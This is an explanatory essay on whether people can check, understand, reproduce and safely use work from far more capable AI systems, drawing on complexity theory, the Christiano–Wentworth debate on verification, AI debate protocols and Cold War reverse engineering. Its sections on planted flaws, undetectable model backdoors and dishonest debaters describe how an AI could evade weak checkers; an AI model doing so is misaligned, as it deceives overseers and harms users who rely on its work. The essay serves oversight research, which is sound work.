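# Whether humans can verify, reproduce and safely use what far more capable AI systems produce

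## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can produce proofs, programs, research findings, and designs for drugs or machines that people then use. When a system is far more capable than its users, they have to judge work that they could not have done themselves. Part of this problem is called scalable oversight, the supervision of stronger AI systems by weaker ones. The wider question is whether people can verify, understand and independently reproduce the system's work, and use it without being harmed by flaws they missed. The answer matters greatly in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent harm from AI systems, because some plans there have people act on research by systems that nobody yet has grounds to trust. One such plan is automated alignment research, in which AI systems do the research meant to make later AI systems safe.

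Suppose that a twentieth-century engineer gives a tenth-century householder a working air conditioner and its exact blueprint. The case adapts an example in *strong uncontainability*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the early writing on AI safety appeared. The householder understands the problem of a hot house and can propose remedies, such as building somewhere cooler or diverting a stream through the living room. But nobody in the tenth century knew how the pressure of a gas relates to its temperature, or that electricity can drive a compressor, so the blueprint would give the householder no reason to expect the machine to cool anything.

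A companion entry, Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, adds the important qualification that the observer would not recognise the design as a solution "without running the air conditioner". Given a power supply, the householder can switch the machine on and feel the cold air, and so learn that it works even though reading the design did not show this. But an afternoon's use would not show whether the fluid in the pipes is poisonous, whether the wiring will start a fire in the third summer, or what to do when the machine stops.

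### Four things to do with an artifact

An *artifact* is anything a system produces that others can take and use. The householder might do four things with this one. *Checking* it means establishing that it meets a stated requirement, with or without knowing why it does. *Understanding* it means knowing why it works, well enough to predict when it will fail and to adapt it. *Reproducing* it means making a working copy with one's own tools, materials and people. *Deploying* it means putting it to use where a failure would matter. People who say that a country or a company "has" a technology usually mean that it can do all four, but often it can do only some of them.

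Medicine is the standard example of checking without understanding. If a drug is shown to be safe and to have some efficacy, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not require its mechanism of action (the biological interaction that produces its effect) to be known. The review *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)* gives metformin, a common treatment for type 2 diabetes, as an example of a drug whose mechanism remains unclear. In *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*, Lau and Seifert (2025) classed 49 of the 583 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2013 and 2023 as having an unclear mechanism, and counted 12 of 424 for the European Medicines Agency.

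The biologist Matthew Carter does not think this can carry over to the products of AI, and argues in *The Legibility Problem* that "discoveries that cannot be interpreted cannot be deployed". Carter's answer to the metformin case is that the drug came out of a long chain of human work, from herbal medicine through chemical purification and animal studies to clinical trials, and a discovery by an AI system might have no such chain behind it. That difference is real, but the chain mostly supplied checks, and people can run trials on a molecule wherever it came from. A doctor has to be able to interpret only the dose, which patients should take the drug and the warning signs. Carter allows that legibility is a matter of degree. If so, the disagreement is about how much of it deployment needs.

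People can understand a technology without being able to reproduce it, as jet engines show. In the mid-1970s the British firm Rolls-Royce licensed a Chinese factory to build its Spey military engine. Unlike the householder, the Chinese engineers could learn the relevant physics from textbooks. Cheung, Lucyshyn and Rigilano (2019), in *The Role of Technology Transfers in China's Defense Technological and Industrial Development*, record that the factory also acquired advanced machine tools and test equipment and sent 400 engineers and workers to Britain for training. According to Holderness, Velazquez and colleagues, in *Powering Proliferation*, reaching production was expected to take about 10 years but took about 30.

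Cheung and his co-authors explain the delay by a lack of *absorptive capacity*, a recipient's ability to recognise, take in and use knowledge from outside. This includes potential capacity, which covers acquiring and making sense of knowledge, and realised capacity, which covers turning it into output. They judged that China had a good deal of potential capacity but too little realised capacity. Holderness and colleagues also point to tacit knowledge, skill that nobody has written down. But China now makes its own single-crystal superalloys, the heat-resistant metals in turbine blades, and uses them widely in new engines, according to People's Daily's *China pushes superalloy R&D for aircraft engines* (2026).

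Other combinations are more familiar. Bakers reproduced leavened bread for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast was alive. A structural engineer may understand exactly why a bridge stands but have no way to check a weld that is now under concrete. Airline passengers deploy an aircraft, in the sense that they stake their lives on it, without understanding, verifying or reproducing it. Their confidence is reasonable because engineers and inspectors have checked the aircraft. There may be no one who can do the same for an artifact from a far more capable AI system, so the question is what any person or institution could do, rather than what the typical user does.

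### How large a gap, and at what

The *capability gap* is how far the producer's ability exceeds that of the people who receive the artifact. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, offer a way to put a number on it. They treat oversight as a game between a "Guard", usually the less capable player, and a "Houdini" who tries to get something past the Guard. Each player receives an Elo score, a rating borrowed from chess in which only differences count. If the Guard's score is $E_G$ and the Houdini's is $E_H$, the Guard wins with probability

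$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

Equal scores give the Guard an even chance. A 200-point deficit cuts that chance to about 24 percent, and a 400-point deficit cuts it to about 9 percent.

These scores measure skill at one particular game. Engels and colleagues separate them from a score for general ability and relate the two with a line that is flat at both ends. Below some minimum of general ability, a player cannot play the game at all. Above it, skill rises in proportion until it reaches a ceiling, after which further ability makes no difference. For example, two perfect tic-tac-toe players always draw, even if one has much greater general ability. The same gap in general ability can therefore produce a hopeless mismatch at one task and none at another, so "far more capable" means little unless the task is specified.

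The formula is also limited to checking, since it predicts who wins a contest over whether something gets past the checker. Nobody has a comparable scale for how far a recipient is from understanding a design or being able to build it.

### What a check is a check of

Checking an artifact requires a *specification*, an exact statement of what the artifact must do. For the air conditioner, it might be "keep this room below 25 degrees", which the householder can test. The householder also wants not to be poisoned, but the specification doesn't include that, so tests against it won't check for poisoning.

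Paracetamol, known in North America as acetaminophen, shows how far the use of a product can move beyond its specification. Nicolas, Leoni and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Paracetamol* that people worldwide take tens of billions of doses a year. The drug's efficacy against fever and acute pain is well established. Doctors then recommended it for long-term conditions as well, partly by extrapolating from acute pain, but large trials later found little or no benefit in osteoarthritis and chronic low back pain. Overdose also became a leading cause of acute liver failure. The original checks were sound, but they did not cover everything people went on to do with the drug. Early clinical work also erred in the other direction by wrongly linking paracetamol to blood disorders, which helped keep a useful drug out of medicine for decades while doctors prescribed more toxic relatives of it.

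A producer can supply a *certificate*, extra information that lets a weaker party check an answer with little work. For example, the factors 83 and 97 are a certificate for the claim that 8,051 is not a prime number. Someone who has them can confirm the claim with one multiplication, without trusting the source or trying one divisor after another.

### Honest errors and planted flaws

An artifact can fail its user through an *honest error*, which the producer did not intend, or a *planted flaw*, which the producer chose because the checker would miss it. The two look identical from outside, but a passed check is weaker evidence against planted flaws because they were chosen to escape it.

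If a program gives wrong answers on one input in a hundred, scattered haphazardly, and a tester tries 500 inputs at random, the chance that all 500 come out right is 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7 percent. A clean run is therefore strong evidence that the program does not fail that often. But a producer who wants the program to fail, and knows how the tester works, can make it misbehave on a single input, such as one particular 20-digit number, and feed in that number later. Even 500 million random tests will almost certainly miss it.

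Put generally, let $f$ be the probability, before any check, that the artifact has a flaw, and $d$ the probability that the check catches a flaw if there is one. If the check never rejects sound work, the probability that a flaw remains after a pass is

$$\frac{f(1-d)}{1-fd}$$

If $f$ is 10 percent and $d$ is 90 percent, a pass lowers the risk to about 1 percent. If the producer has picked a flaw that the same check catches only 5 percent of the time, a pass leaves the risk at 9.5 percent, barely below the original 10 percent. A track record of catching honest errors is therefore no guide to $d$ when the producer chooses its flaws. Adding more checks of the same kind does not help much, because a flaw that gets past one tends to get past the rest.

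Some checks hold up better against a producer intent on harm. A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a mathematical proof, so no gap can be hidden in an unchecked step. Random testing also remains useful when a flaw must show up often to do damage. But even an exhaustive check covers only the specification, and the producer can still do harm through whatever the specification leaves out.

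Governments have planted flaws in technology that others wanted. In 1981 the United States learned, through a KGB officer secretly working for French intelligence, which Western products Soviet spies were still trying to obtain. In *The Farewell Dossier*, Weiss recounts proposing to the director of the CIA that America supply altered versions of them that would "appear genuine but would later fail". By his account, doctored chips ended up in Soviet military equipment and flawed turbines on a gas pipeline, and the Soviets never detected the programme. The scheme was his idea, so his account deserves some caution, but his reasoning is still instructive. Weiss thought the scheme would work even if it leaked, because the Soviets would then start to reject everything their spies brought home. A recipient who knows that some artifacts carry planted flaws, and cannot tell which, loses the use of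 the sound ones too.

Customers of the Swiss firm Crypto AG used flawed cipher machines for years and were satisfied with them. According to DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?*, the American and West German intelligence services ran the company jointly and from 1970 rigged its machines so that they could read the traffic. More than 120 countries bought from the firm. Its clients included Iran, India, Pakistan and the Vatican, according to the Daily Herald, and none of them knew who owned it. Buyers were paying for secrecy. They could easily confirm that one machine scrambled a message and another restored it, but it was much harder to test whether anyone else could read it.

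AI systems can also produce flaws that fall between ordinary mistakes and planted ones. If developers train a system by rewarding work that passes a certain check, they also reward mistakes that the check misses. The mistakes that survive training will cluster where the check is weak, as planted flaws do, even if the system did not intend them.

### Why past technology counts as evidence, and how far

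States and firms have long tried to use artifacts from more advanced makers, often with ample money and strong motives. Their experience can show which of the four uses tends to fail and what kind of help matters. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (*International Security*, 2019) argues that advanced weapons have become harder to imitate because they have grown more complex, even as globalisation and better communications have spread knowledge. If complexity causes the difficulty, complex objects designed by AI systems should also be hard to imitate.

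*Strong uncontainability* makes a bolder inference. People in the tenth century could not have anticipated the methods of the twentieth, although both groups were human, and it would be odd if the present generation were the first to know all the laws of nature. The entry also gives the best reply, which is that people know some domains very well. Chemists have observed the rules of their subject so precisely that we can expect no intelligence, however great, to turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. How much a recipient should fear the unknown depends on the domain, and human psychology, the entry's own example, is far less well understood than chemistry.

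One limit of the historical comparison is that the gaps were small. Holderness and colleagues put the traditional lag of Chinese jet engines behind Western ones at roughly 30 years, and Weiss describes Soviet computing as more than a decade behind. These were industrial societies that knew the same physics and were separated by a generation or less of engineering. The lagging side's difficulties therefore suggest worse ones across a larger gap, but its successes give little reason to expect success there.

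The other limit is that the makers were human, which made copying easier in some ways and harder in others. Human makers share their recipients' senses, working concepts and kinds of factory, and a rival can hire them, train under them or spy on them. Carter observes that AI systems doing science would have no intrinsic reason to stay within human conceptual categories. But human makers usually wanted to keep their secrets. An AI system can answer questions about its design for as long as people ask, and can write certificates and training manuals on request. That is more help than most copyists had, though people would also have to check whether the answers are truthful.

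### The kinds of evidence

Mathematical theory is the only evidence that applies to a capability gap of any size between humans and AI. It can establish when checking an answer takes less work than finding one, but only for exactly specified problems. The history of copying is mainly evidence about reproduction, and it covers full-scale cases with real stakes and objects that are harder to specify. Field studies of laboratories and workshops examine reproduction more closely and can show how much of a working practice the documents leave out.

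In controlled experiments, researchers can vary the gap in capability. In one design, a *weaker judge*, a person or model assessing the work of a more capable producer, rules on questions whose answers the researchers already know. They can then measure error rates and plant flaws in the work, but only on tasks that somebody can already mark. Experiments on understanding test whether people can learn from a system that outplays them, or work out how an unfamiliar device functions by taking it apart.

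The most direct evidence comes from what AI systems have already made. Proofs have exact specifications, most software has partial ones, and drugs, materials and forecasts have to be tested in the real world. Comparing these three groups shows how the quality of a specification affects what people can safely accept. The evidence is more useful for studying accidental errors than planted flaws, because an output with an undetected planted flaw would be recorded as a success.

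## When checking a result is easier than producing it

Checking the factors of a number can be much easier than finding them. One multiplication confirms that 8,051 is 83 × 97, but someone who tried dividing by 2, 3, 5 and each later prime in turn would need 23 attempts to find those factors. The same method would take more than $10^{127}$ attempts on RSA-260, a 260-digit product of two primes. The company behind RSA encryption, which is secure only if factoring is hard, published the number as a challenge in 1991. Mathematicians have far better methods, but even the slightly smaller RSA-250 took a team several months and thousands of computers to factor in 2020 (Hall, 2026, *What’s the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*).

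On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit number and claimed that it divides RSA-260. He gave few details, and Hall at first reported that he had apparently used no AI. Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that Lu had in fact used Devin, Cognition's coding agent. Anyone could check the result without knowing his method, by dividing RSA-260 by the number and finding no remainder. Weis (2026) then used Anthropic's model Claude to factor a still larger number, and published the factors in *RSA-896* later that month. His post contains only the number, its two factors and one sentence of explanation, which is enough for a sceptic to check the result.

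Factoring becomes even harder relative to checking as numbers get longer. Cook (2026), in *New RSA number factored*, estimates that a 2,048-bit key, the minimum size now recommended, would take about $10^{10}$ times as much effort to factor as RSA-260. Checking the factors would take only about six times as much, because the effort of long multiplication grows with the square of the number's length.

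### Certificates and the class NP

Computer scientists count a procedure as fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. They call such a running time *polynomial*. The class *NP* contains the yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have certificates that a fast procedure can check. More exactly, a problem is in NP if there is a polynomial-time checker $V$ and a polynomial $p$ such that, for every input $x$,

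$$x \text{ is a "yes" input} \iff V(x,w) \text{ accepts for some } w \text{ of length at most } p(|x|)$$

Here $w$ is the certificate. If the right answer is "no", every possible certificate fails, so the guarantee doesn't weaken as the capability gap grows.

The standard example is 3-SAT. Its input is a list of conditions on variables that can each be true or false. Each condition joins three requirements with "or", such as "a is true, or b is true, or c is false". The question is whether some assignment of values meets all the conditions. With 100 variables there are about $10^{30}$ assignments to search, but anyone given one that works can confirm it by checking each condition.

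Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP have no fast method of solution, but nobody has proved it. A related conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, held that any method for 3-SAT needs time $2^{cn}$ on $n$ variables, for some fixed $c > 0$. An OpenAI model refuted it in October 2026, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains. The refutation has had no practical effect so far. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the new algorithm still amounts to exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory. There has been progress on factoring too. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports two new lines of attack on older keys, though keys of 2,048 bits and more remain secure. Such advances harm anyone who relies on encryption, but they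 do not harm certificates, because checking factors would be as easy as it is now even if finding them became easy.

A more serious limitation here is that NP requires checkable evidence only for "yes" answers, as the newsletter Computer Things points out. An assignment that meets every condition on a list proves that the list can be satisfied, but nobody knows of a short certificate that would prove, for every impossible list, that no assignment works. Many safety claims are also negative, such as the claim that no input will make a program leak its data.

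### Questioning a stronger prover

A recipient can do better by asking questions. In an *interactive proof*, a verifier with limited computing power questions a prover with unlimited computing power, choosing some of the questions at random. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of a true claim with probability at least 2/3, and no prover may convince it of a false claim with probability above 1/3. Repeating the exchange enough times makes the chance of error arbitrarily small.

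A colour-blind person with a red ball and a green ball can use this method to test whether a friend can tell them apart. The colour-blind person hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again, and asks whether they were swapped. A friend who is bluffing will be right half the time, and has about one chance in a million of being right 20 times in a row. If the friend is right every time, the colour-blind person can be confident that the balls differ, despite being unable to see the difference.

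Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan found in 1990 how to do this for counting *how many* assignments satisfy a formula, a problem with no known short certificates. For example, the formula "$x_1$ or $x_2$" is true for three of its four assignments. Writing 1 for true and 0 for false, the polynomial $g(x_1,x_2) = x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$ equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false, so its four values add up to the count. A dishonest prover might claim that the count is 4.

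1. The verifier asks for the polynomial $s(X) = g(X,0) + g(X,1)$. The honest answer is $X + 1$, but then $s(0) + s(1)$ would be 3 and expose the lie. So the prover sends $2X + 1$, which gives 4.
2. The verifier picks a random number, say 5. By its own formula the prover is now committed to the claim that $g(5,0) + g(5,1) = 11$. The true value is 6.
3. The verifier asks for $g(5,X)$. The honest answer is $5 - 4X$, but the prover needs values at 0 and 1 that add up to 11, so it sends $10 - 9X$.
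4. The verifier picks another random number, say 7, and works out $g(5,7) = -23$ alone. The prover's formula gives $-53$, and the verifier rejects the claim.

Each false line crosses the true one at a single point, so the prover avoids detection only if the verifier picks 0 in the first round or 1 in the second. The same steps work for large formulas, with all arithmetic done modulo a large prime $p$. If there are $n$ variables and the polynomial has degree at most $d$ in each, a false claim goes undetected with probability at most $nd/p$. For 100 variables and 400 conditions, with $p$ just above $2^{100}$, this bound is less than one in $10^{25}$.

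Shamir then extended the method to every problem in *PSPACE*, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. An example is whether the first player can force a win in a board game of limited length. Interactive proofs cannot go beyond PSPACE, so the two classes are equal (IP = PSPACE). Interaction also makes up for the missing "no" certificates. If a program and "misbehave" both have exact mathematical definitions, a prover can convince a verifier that no input makes the program misbehave by proving that the number of bad inputs is zero.

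### What the theorems assume

These guarantees hold against a prover of any ability, but three conditions limit what people can do with them.

Someone has to state the question formally, so that a definition determines the right answer. Verifying the answer can then require very little reading. *Deterministic Factoring in Time $N^{o(1)}$* (Rousseau, 2026) proves a new upper bound on the time needed for factoring, with the proof written in Lean, a widely used proof assistant. The reader has to check a 13-line statement, while the software checks about 35,000 lines of proof. No human-readable explanation of the proof existed when Rousseau posted it. But the reader could still misunderstand those 13 lines, and neither a certificate nor an interactive proof can rule that out.

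The verifier can be weak, but it has to follow the procedure exactly and choose numbers that the prover cannot predict. If a dishonest prover knew that the verifier would choose 5, it could send a formula that is correct at 5 and wrong elsewhere. The theorems do not cover human reviewers, who get tired, skip steps and can be swayed by a persuasive speaker.

The honest prover may also need more computing power than any real machine has, even one running an AI system far more capable than people. To answer the verifier's first question about a 100-variable formula, the prover may have to add up $2^{99}$ values for each point. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2008) reduced this work for computations that divide well into parallel parts, so that the prover does only moderately more work than the computation itself requires.

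### Christiano's claim and Wentworth's objection

Most research and engineering has no formal specification, so the case that checking it is easier than producing it has to rest on experience. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop methods for training AI systems from human feedback, finds that experience encouraging. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) wrote that in research and development "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that people could not check the AI outputs that would matter most.

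Christiano said that physicists can confirm that general relativity explains the known observations far more easily than they could have invented it. He also said that an engineer who can run experiments on a graphics chip can tell whether it is good without being able to build one, and that a mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea. He thought the same was true in philosophy and forecasting, but granted that the evidence there was less objective. Several of his examples depend on conditions, such as being able to run the software, read its tests and get a clear explanation from whoever wrote it.

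John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, suspects that this intuition comes from a biased sample. Checking is easy for problems in NP because NP is defined as the class of problems whose answers are easy to check. *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (Wentworth, 2022) gives an example where checking is harder than producing. Anyone can write a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running, but no procedure can determine for every program whether it halts.

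Christiano replied in the comments under the post that a recipient need not accept arbitrary programs. Someone who asks for a program that halts, and gets one whose behaviour is unclear, can send it back and ask for a plainer one. The producer can also attach a certificate giving the number of steps the program takes to halt, which the recipient can check by running it for that many steps. The same reasoning applies to another commenter's example, the semiprime, which is the product of exactly two primes. Multiplying two primes is easy, and confirming that a large number is a semiprime may require factoring it, but only if the producer withholds the factors.

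Wentworth replied that the example matters because a checker has to cope with whatever it receives, and a hostile producer will look for the case that fools it. He argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every mistake, and he expected that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one meant a death sentence. Christiano answered that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that rule either, and that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching misconduct. Mathematics, where standards of checking are high, gives Wentworth some support. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map, and Percy Heawood exposed the mistake in it only eleven years later.

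They came closest to agreement on software security. Christiano accepted that it is much harder to confirm that arbitrary software is secure than to write secure software, because an attacker can concentrate on hiding one flaw while the defender has to search everywhere. But once somebody points to a particular flaw, others can usually confirm it quickly, and if they can't follow the explanation, the finder can demonstrate the flaw by breaking in. He therefore expected AI systems to help by finding flaws in each other's work. Another commenter objected that however many real flaws a helper reports, nobody ever gets to know that none are left.

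Wentworth also argued that the absence of known counterexamples proves little, because people would have no record of any flaws they couldn't recognise even after an explanation. Christiano thought that researchers could still look for a trend, by checking whether some flaws take an hour to confirm once pointed out and others take ten hours or a hundred. He had looked at entries from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once they were pointed out. This is useful evidence, but it covers only flaws devised by humans.

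In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth (2024) wrote that his disagreements with Christiano about AI came mainly from their different views of how easy checking is. He claimed that if he researched almost any object in his house deeply, he would find it worse than it should be in some way he had not known to look for. Manufacturers have no reason to fix a defect that buyers don't notice. He expected research delegated to AI systems to go wrong in the same way, because the people delegating it don't know what to pay attention to. He still thought that delegating most alignment research had a significant chance of success.

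In the discussion that followed, Wentworth gave the example of choosing the refrigerator that best serves his own long-term values. Even a formal proof that one refrigerator is best would not help, because he could not tell whether its assumptions about his values were right. A commenter replied that this is not a hard problem in the mathematical sense, because nobody has stated it as a mathematical problem. That seems correct, so complexity theory cannot settle the dispute either way. The remaining question is whether people can state what they want, and for much of engineering they can state a good part of it.

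The two men are also partly defending different claims. Checking can be easier than producing and still be too hard. If a design would take human experts 10,000 working years to produce, and checking it takes one percent of that effort, checking would still take them 100 working years. In Christiano's examples, producers and checkers have similar minds and training. The examples therefore support the claim that checking is easier than producing much better than they support the claim that people could check the work of far more capable AI systems.

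### What Rice's theorem rules out

Wentworth's halting example is one case of a general result. Henry Rice proved in the 1950s that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. To see why, suppose a perfect checker could determine, for every program, whether it ever prints the number 7. For any program $P$, we could write a new program that runs $P$ silently and then prints 7. The new program prints 7 exactly when $P$ halts, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

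The theorem concerns a checker that must give the right answer for *every* program. It doesn't apply to a checker that may also answer "can't tell" and rejects whatever it can't settle. For example, a program with no loops and no calls to itself must halt, and a simple scan confirms that it has neither. Such a checker can avoid accepting any bad program, though it will reject some sound ones.

It is hard to tell whether a piece of raw HTML, the code behind web pages, is harmless, so many websites already have visitors post in a simpler notation that can express little besides headings, links and bold type. The producer can also do the harder part of the work. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, in *Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification*, distinguish discovering true statements about a program from checking statements that someone else supplies, and prove a version of Rice's theorem that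 applies to both. As their title indicates, discovery is harder. A recipient can therefore require the producer to deliver a program together with a proof that it meets the specification, and reject anything that arrives without one. This also rules out every design that works but that nobody can prove to work.

### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

A machine-learning model, such as a neural network, is harder to check than a conventional program because training sets its numerical parameters, rather than a programmer writing them for people to read. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest trainer can deliver a model that behaves normally but contains a *backdoor*, a hidden way for the trainer to change its output by slightly altering the input. The proof assumes, as is standard in cryptography,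 that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any feasible computation to solve.

In any model, a trainer can plant a backdoor that nobody can find by feeding the model inputs and looking at the outputs. In certain simple kinds of model, the backdoor stays hidden even from someone who has all the parameters and the training data, because no efficient test can distinguish the tampered model from a clean one. The second result doesn't extend to every kind of neural network, and neither result shows how often real models contain backdoors.

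Christiano's point that a flaw is easy to confirm once someone reveals it still holds here, because whoever has the key can demonstrate the backdoor. But an independent critic without the key, however honest and hard-working, cannot find it unless they can break the underlying cryptography. Certificates get much of their value from the hardness of certain problems, and a dishonest producer can use that same hardness to hide a backdoor.

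The recipient of a model may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, showed how to do this when the function the model is meant to compute has a suitable mathematical structure. Training a model from scratch would also work, but that is reproduction and requires the data, computing power and skill.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can locate

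If one strong AI system can mislead a weak judge, a second one might expose it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. It showed that, if both sides play perfectly, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE. The debaters break a large claim into smaller ones and follow the disputed branch until they reach a step that the judge can check directly. Later experiments measured how well debate works with real judges, but the theory also has a difficulty.

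A dishonest debater can build a long argument that must contain a mistake, even though neither side can find it. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) calls this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. Suppose the question is whether a 600-digit number is prime, and the number is in fact the product of two large primes. The dishonest debater says it is prime because it has no divisor in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half. Fast tests can show the honest debater that the number is not prime, but they don't reveal its factors, so the honest debater knows that one of the two statements is false and has to guess which. The dishonest debater then splits the half the honest debater picks in two, and so on. After 20 rounds, the honest debater has about one chance in a million of having guessed correctly every time.

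In this example, the honest debater could get around this problem by teaching the judge the fast test. On other questions, there may be no other way to establish the truth. The judge also can't reject every argument that a critic calls flawed without saying where the flaw is, because dishonest critics would say the same of sound arguments.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) change the rules of debate in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* so that the honest side no longer has to locate the mistake. A *prover* breaks its claim into smaller ones, and an *estimator* states how probable each of them is. The prover can challenge an estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point. If one of a million steps is wrong, the estimator can give each step a probability of 0.999999. The prover cannot locate the mistake either, so it cannot show that any particular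 estimate is off. But if the steps are treated as independent, the chance that all million hold is about 37 percent, which is too low to establish the conclusion.

Under this protocol, an honest debater can win using about as much computation as its opponent, but only if its argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts don't overturn the conclusion. A long argument in which every step must hold is not stable. Proof assistants can check such arguments in mathematics. It is an open question how many true conclusions have stable arguments in research that nobody can formalise.

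### What a review leaves behind

In practice, reviewers will often catch some flaws and miss others. Suppose an AI system delivers 1,000 pieces of work, one in ten of which is flawed, and reviewers reject 95 percent of the flawed pieces and none of the sound ones. They accept 900 sound pieces and 5 flawed ones, so about 0.55 percent of the accepted work is flawed ($5/905 \approx 0.0055$).

Now suppose the system chooses flaws that the reviewers are likely to miss, and they catch only 20 percent of them. They accept 80 flawed pieces along with the 900 sound ones, so the flawed share of accepted pieces rises to about 8 percent ($80/980$). The difference matters more when a project needs many results to be right. If it depends on 50 accepted pieces, and flaws occur independently, the chance that all 50 are sound is about 76 percent in the earlier case and 1.4 percent in this one.

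The reviewers would probably conclude, wrongly, that the system that plants flaws is the more reliable one, because they reject 95 pieces in the first case and only 20 in the second. A second team with the same training and habits would miss most of the 80 flawed pieces that the first team missed. A different kind of check that caught 95 percent of those 80 would leave 4, and bring the proportion of flawed work back down to about 0.4 percent.

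## The record of copying more advanced technology

Most of the evidence on reproduction, which the theory of checking does not cover, comes from governments that spent heavily to get a rival's aircraft, missile or computer. They usually began with a working sample, which they could run, take apart and compare with their own version. Working out from a finished object how it functions or how it was made is called reverse engineering. One such effort produced a heavy bomber in under two years, while China's licensed version of the Spey jet engine took about thirty.

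### The Tu-4 bomber

In 1944 three American B-29 bombers made emergency landings at Vladivostok. The Soviet Union, then at peace with Japan, kept the aircraft. It had no comparable bomber. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009) puts the cost of the B-29 programme at about $3 billion, more than the Manhattan Project cost. In June 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to drop his own long-range bomber and copy the American one within two years.

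Tupolev's teams dismantled one B-29, kept a second as a reference and went on flying the third. They had to reproduce about 105,000 parts, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R*, which draws largely on the writings of Tupolev's colleague Leonid Kerber. A thousand draftsmen produced 40,000 detailed drawings, and more than 900 factories and institutes took part. The first copy, the Tu-4, left the factory in February 1947 and flew in May, 23 months after Stalin's order. When three Tu-4s flew over Moscow that August, Western observers at first took them for the missing B-29s. Soviet factories built about 850, according to CBS News' *Piece By Piece*.

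Stalin insisted on an exact copy because a change to one part would force changes to others. Exact copying also lets people reproduce a design without knowing which details matter. The team even reproduced a repair patch on the fuselage, though Kerber explained such details as protection against the secret police, who might have treated any deviation as disobedience.

The available materials still forced some departures from the original. The standard skin of a B-29 was 1/16 of an inch (1.5875 millimetres) thick, and Soviet mills, which worked in metric gauges, could not roll it. Engineers had to work out how strong each part needed to be and then choose a slightly thicker or thinner sheet, between 0.8 and 1.8 millimetres. They also had to analyse the plastics, synthetic fabrics and lubricants before anyone could make substitutes. The finished aircraft weighed only about one percent more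 than a B-29, a match that nobody could have achieved just by tracing shapes. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes drawings that converted American measurements to metric, whereas Smithsonian Magazine reports that Tupolev decided early on not to convert the units because it would take too long.

Several important parts were not copies. Soviet firms had built American Wright engines under licence for years, and the designer Arkadiy Shvetsov used that experience to supply his own engine, which was slightly more powerful than the B-29's. Soviet 23-millimetre cannon replaced the machine guns. No Soviet factory could make the huge tyres, so agents bought them on the war-surplus market in the West. The team did copy the electronic system that let gunners aim remote turrets, which Western observers had thought beyond Soviet industry.

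At first, the Tu-4 had engine fires, runaway propellers and landing gear that would not extend. The B-29 had also suffered from engine fires and propeller trouble, and both sides needed time in service to fix these problems. Having a finished example did not let the Soviet engineers skip that stage. The copy also did not quite do what Stalin wanted, since it could reach New York or Chicago only on a one-way flight. Copying the B-29 forced the whole Soviet aircraft industry to learn new materials and methods, which both magazines treat as the project's most important result.

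### A rocket, an engine and a missile

The Soviet Union copied the German V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile, with help from some of its makers. After the war, Soviet engineers in occupied Germany collected parts, reconstructed drawings and employed German specialists. In October 1946 the authorities moved many of those specialists to the Soviet Union, including Helmut Gröttrup, who had worked on the missile's guidance. German and Soviet engineers fired V-2s together in 1947, and the Soviet copy, the R-1, first flew successfully in October 1948, six years after the V-2 did.

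The Germans could supply know-how that the drawings left out, but not the industrial base that had built the V-2. Soviet plants could match fewer than half of the rocket's grades of steel, so designers had to find and test replacements. The R-1 did not enter service until 1950, and by then Soviet engineers were already working on longer-range designs of their own.

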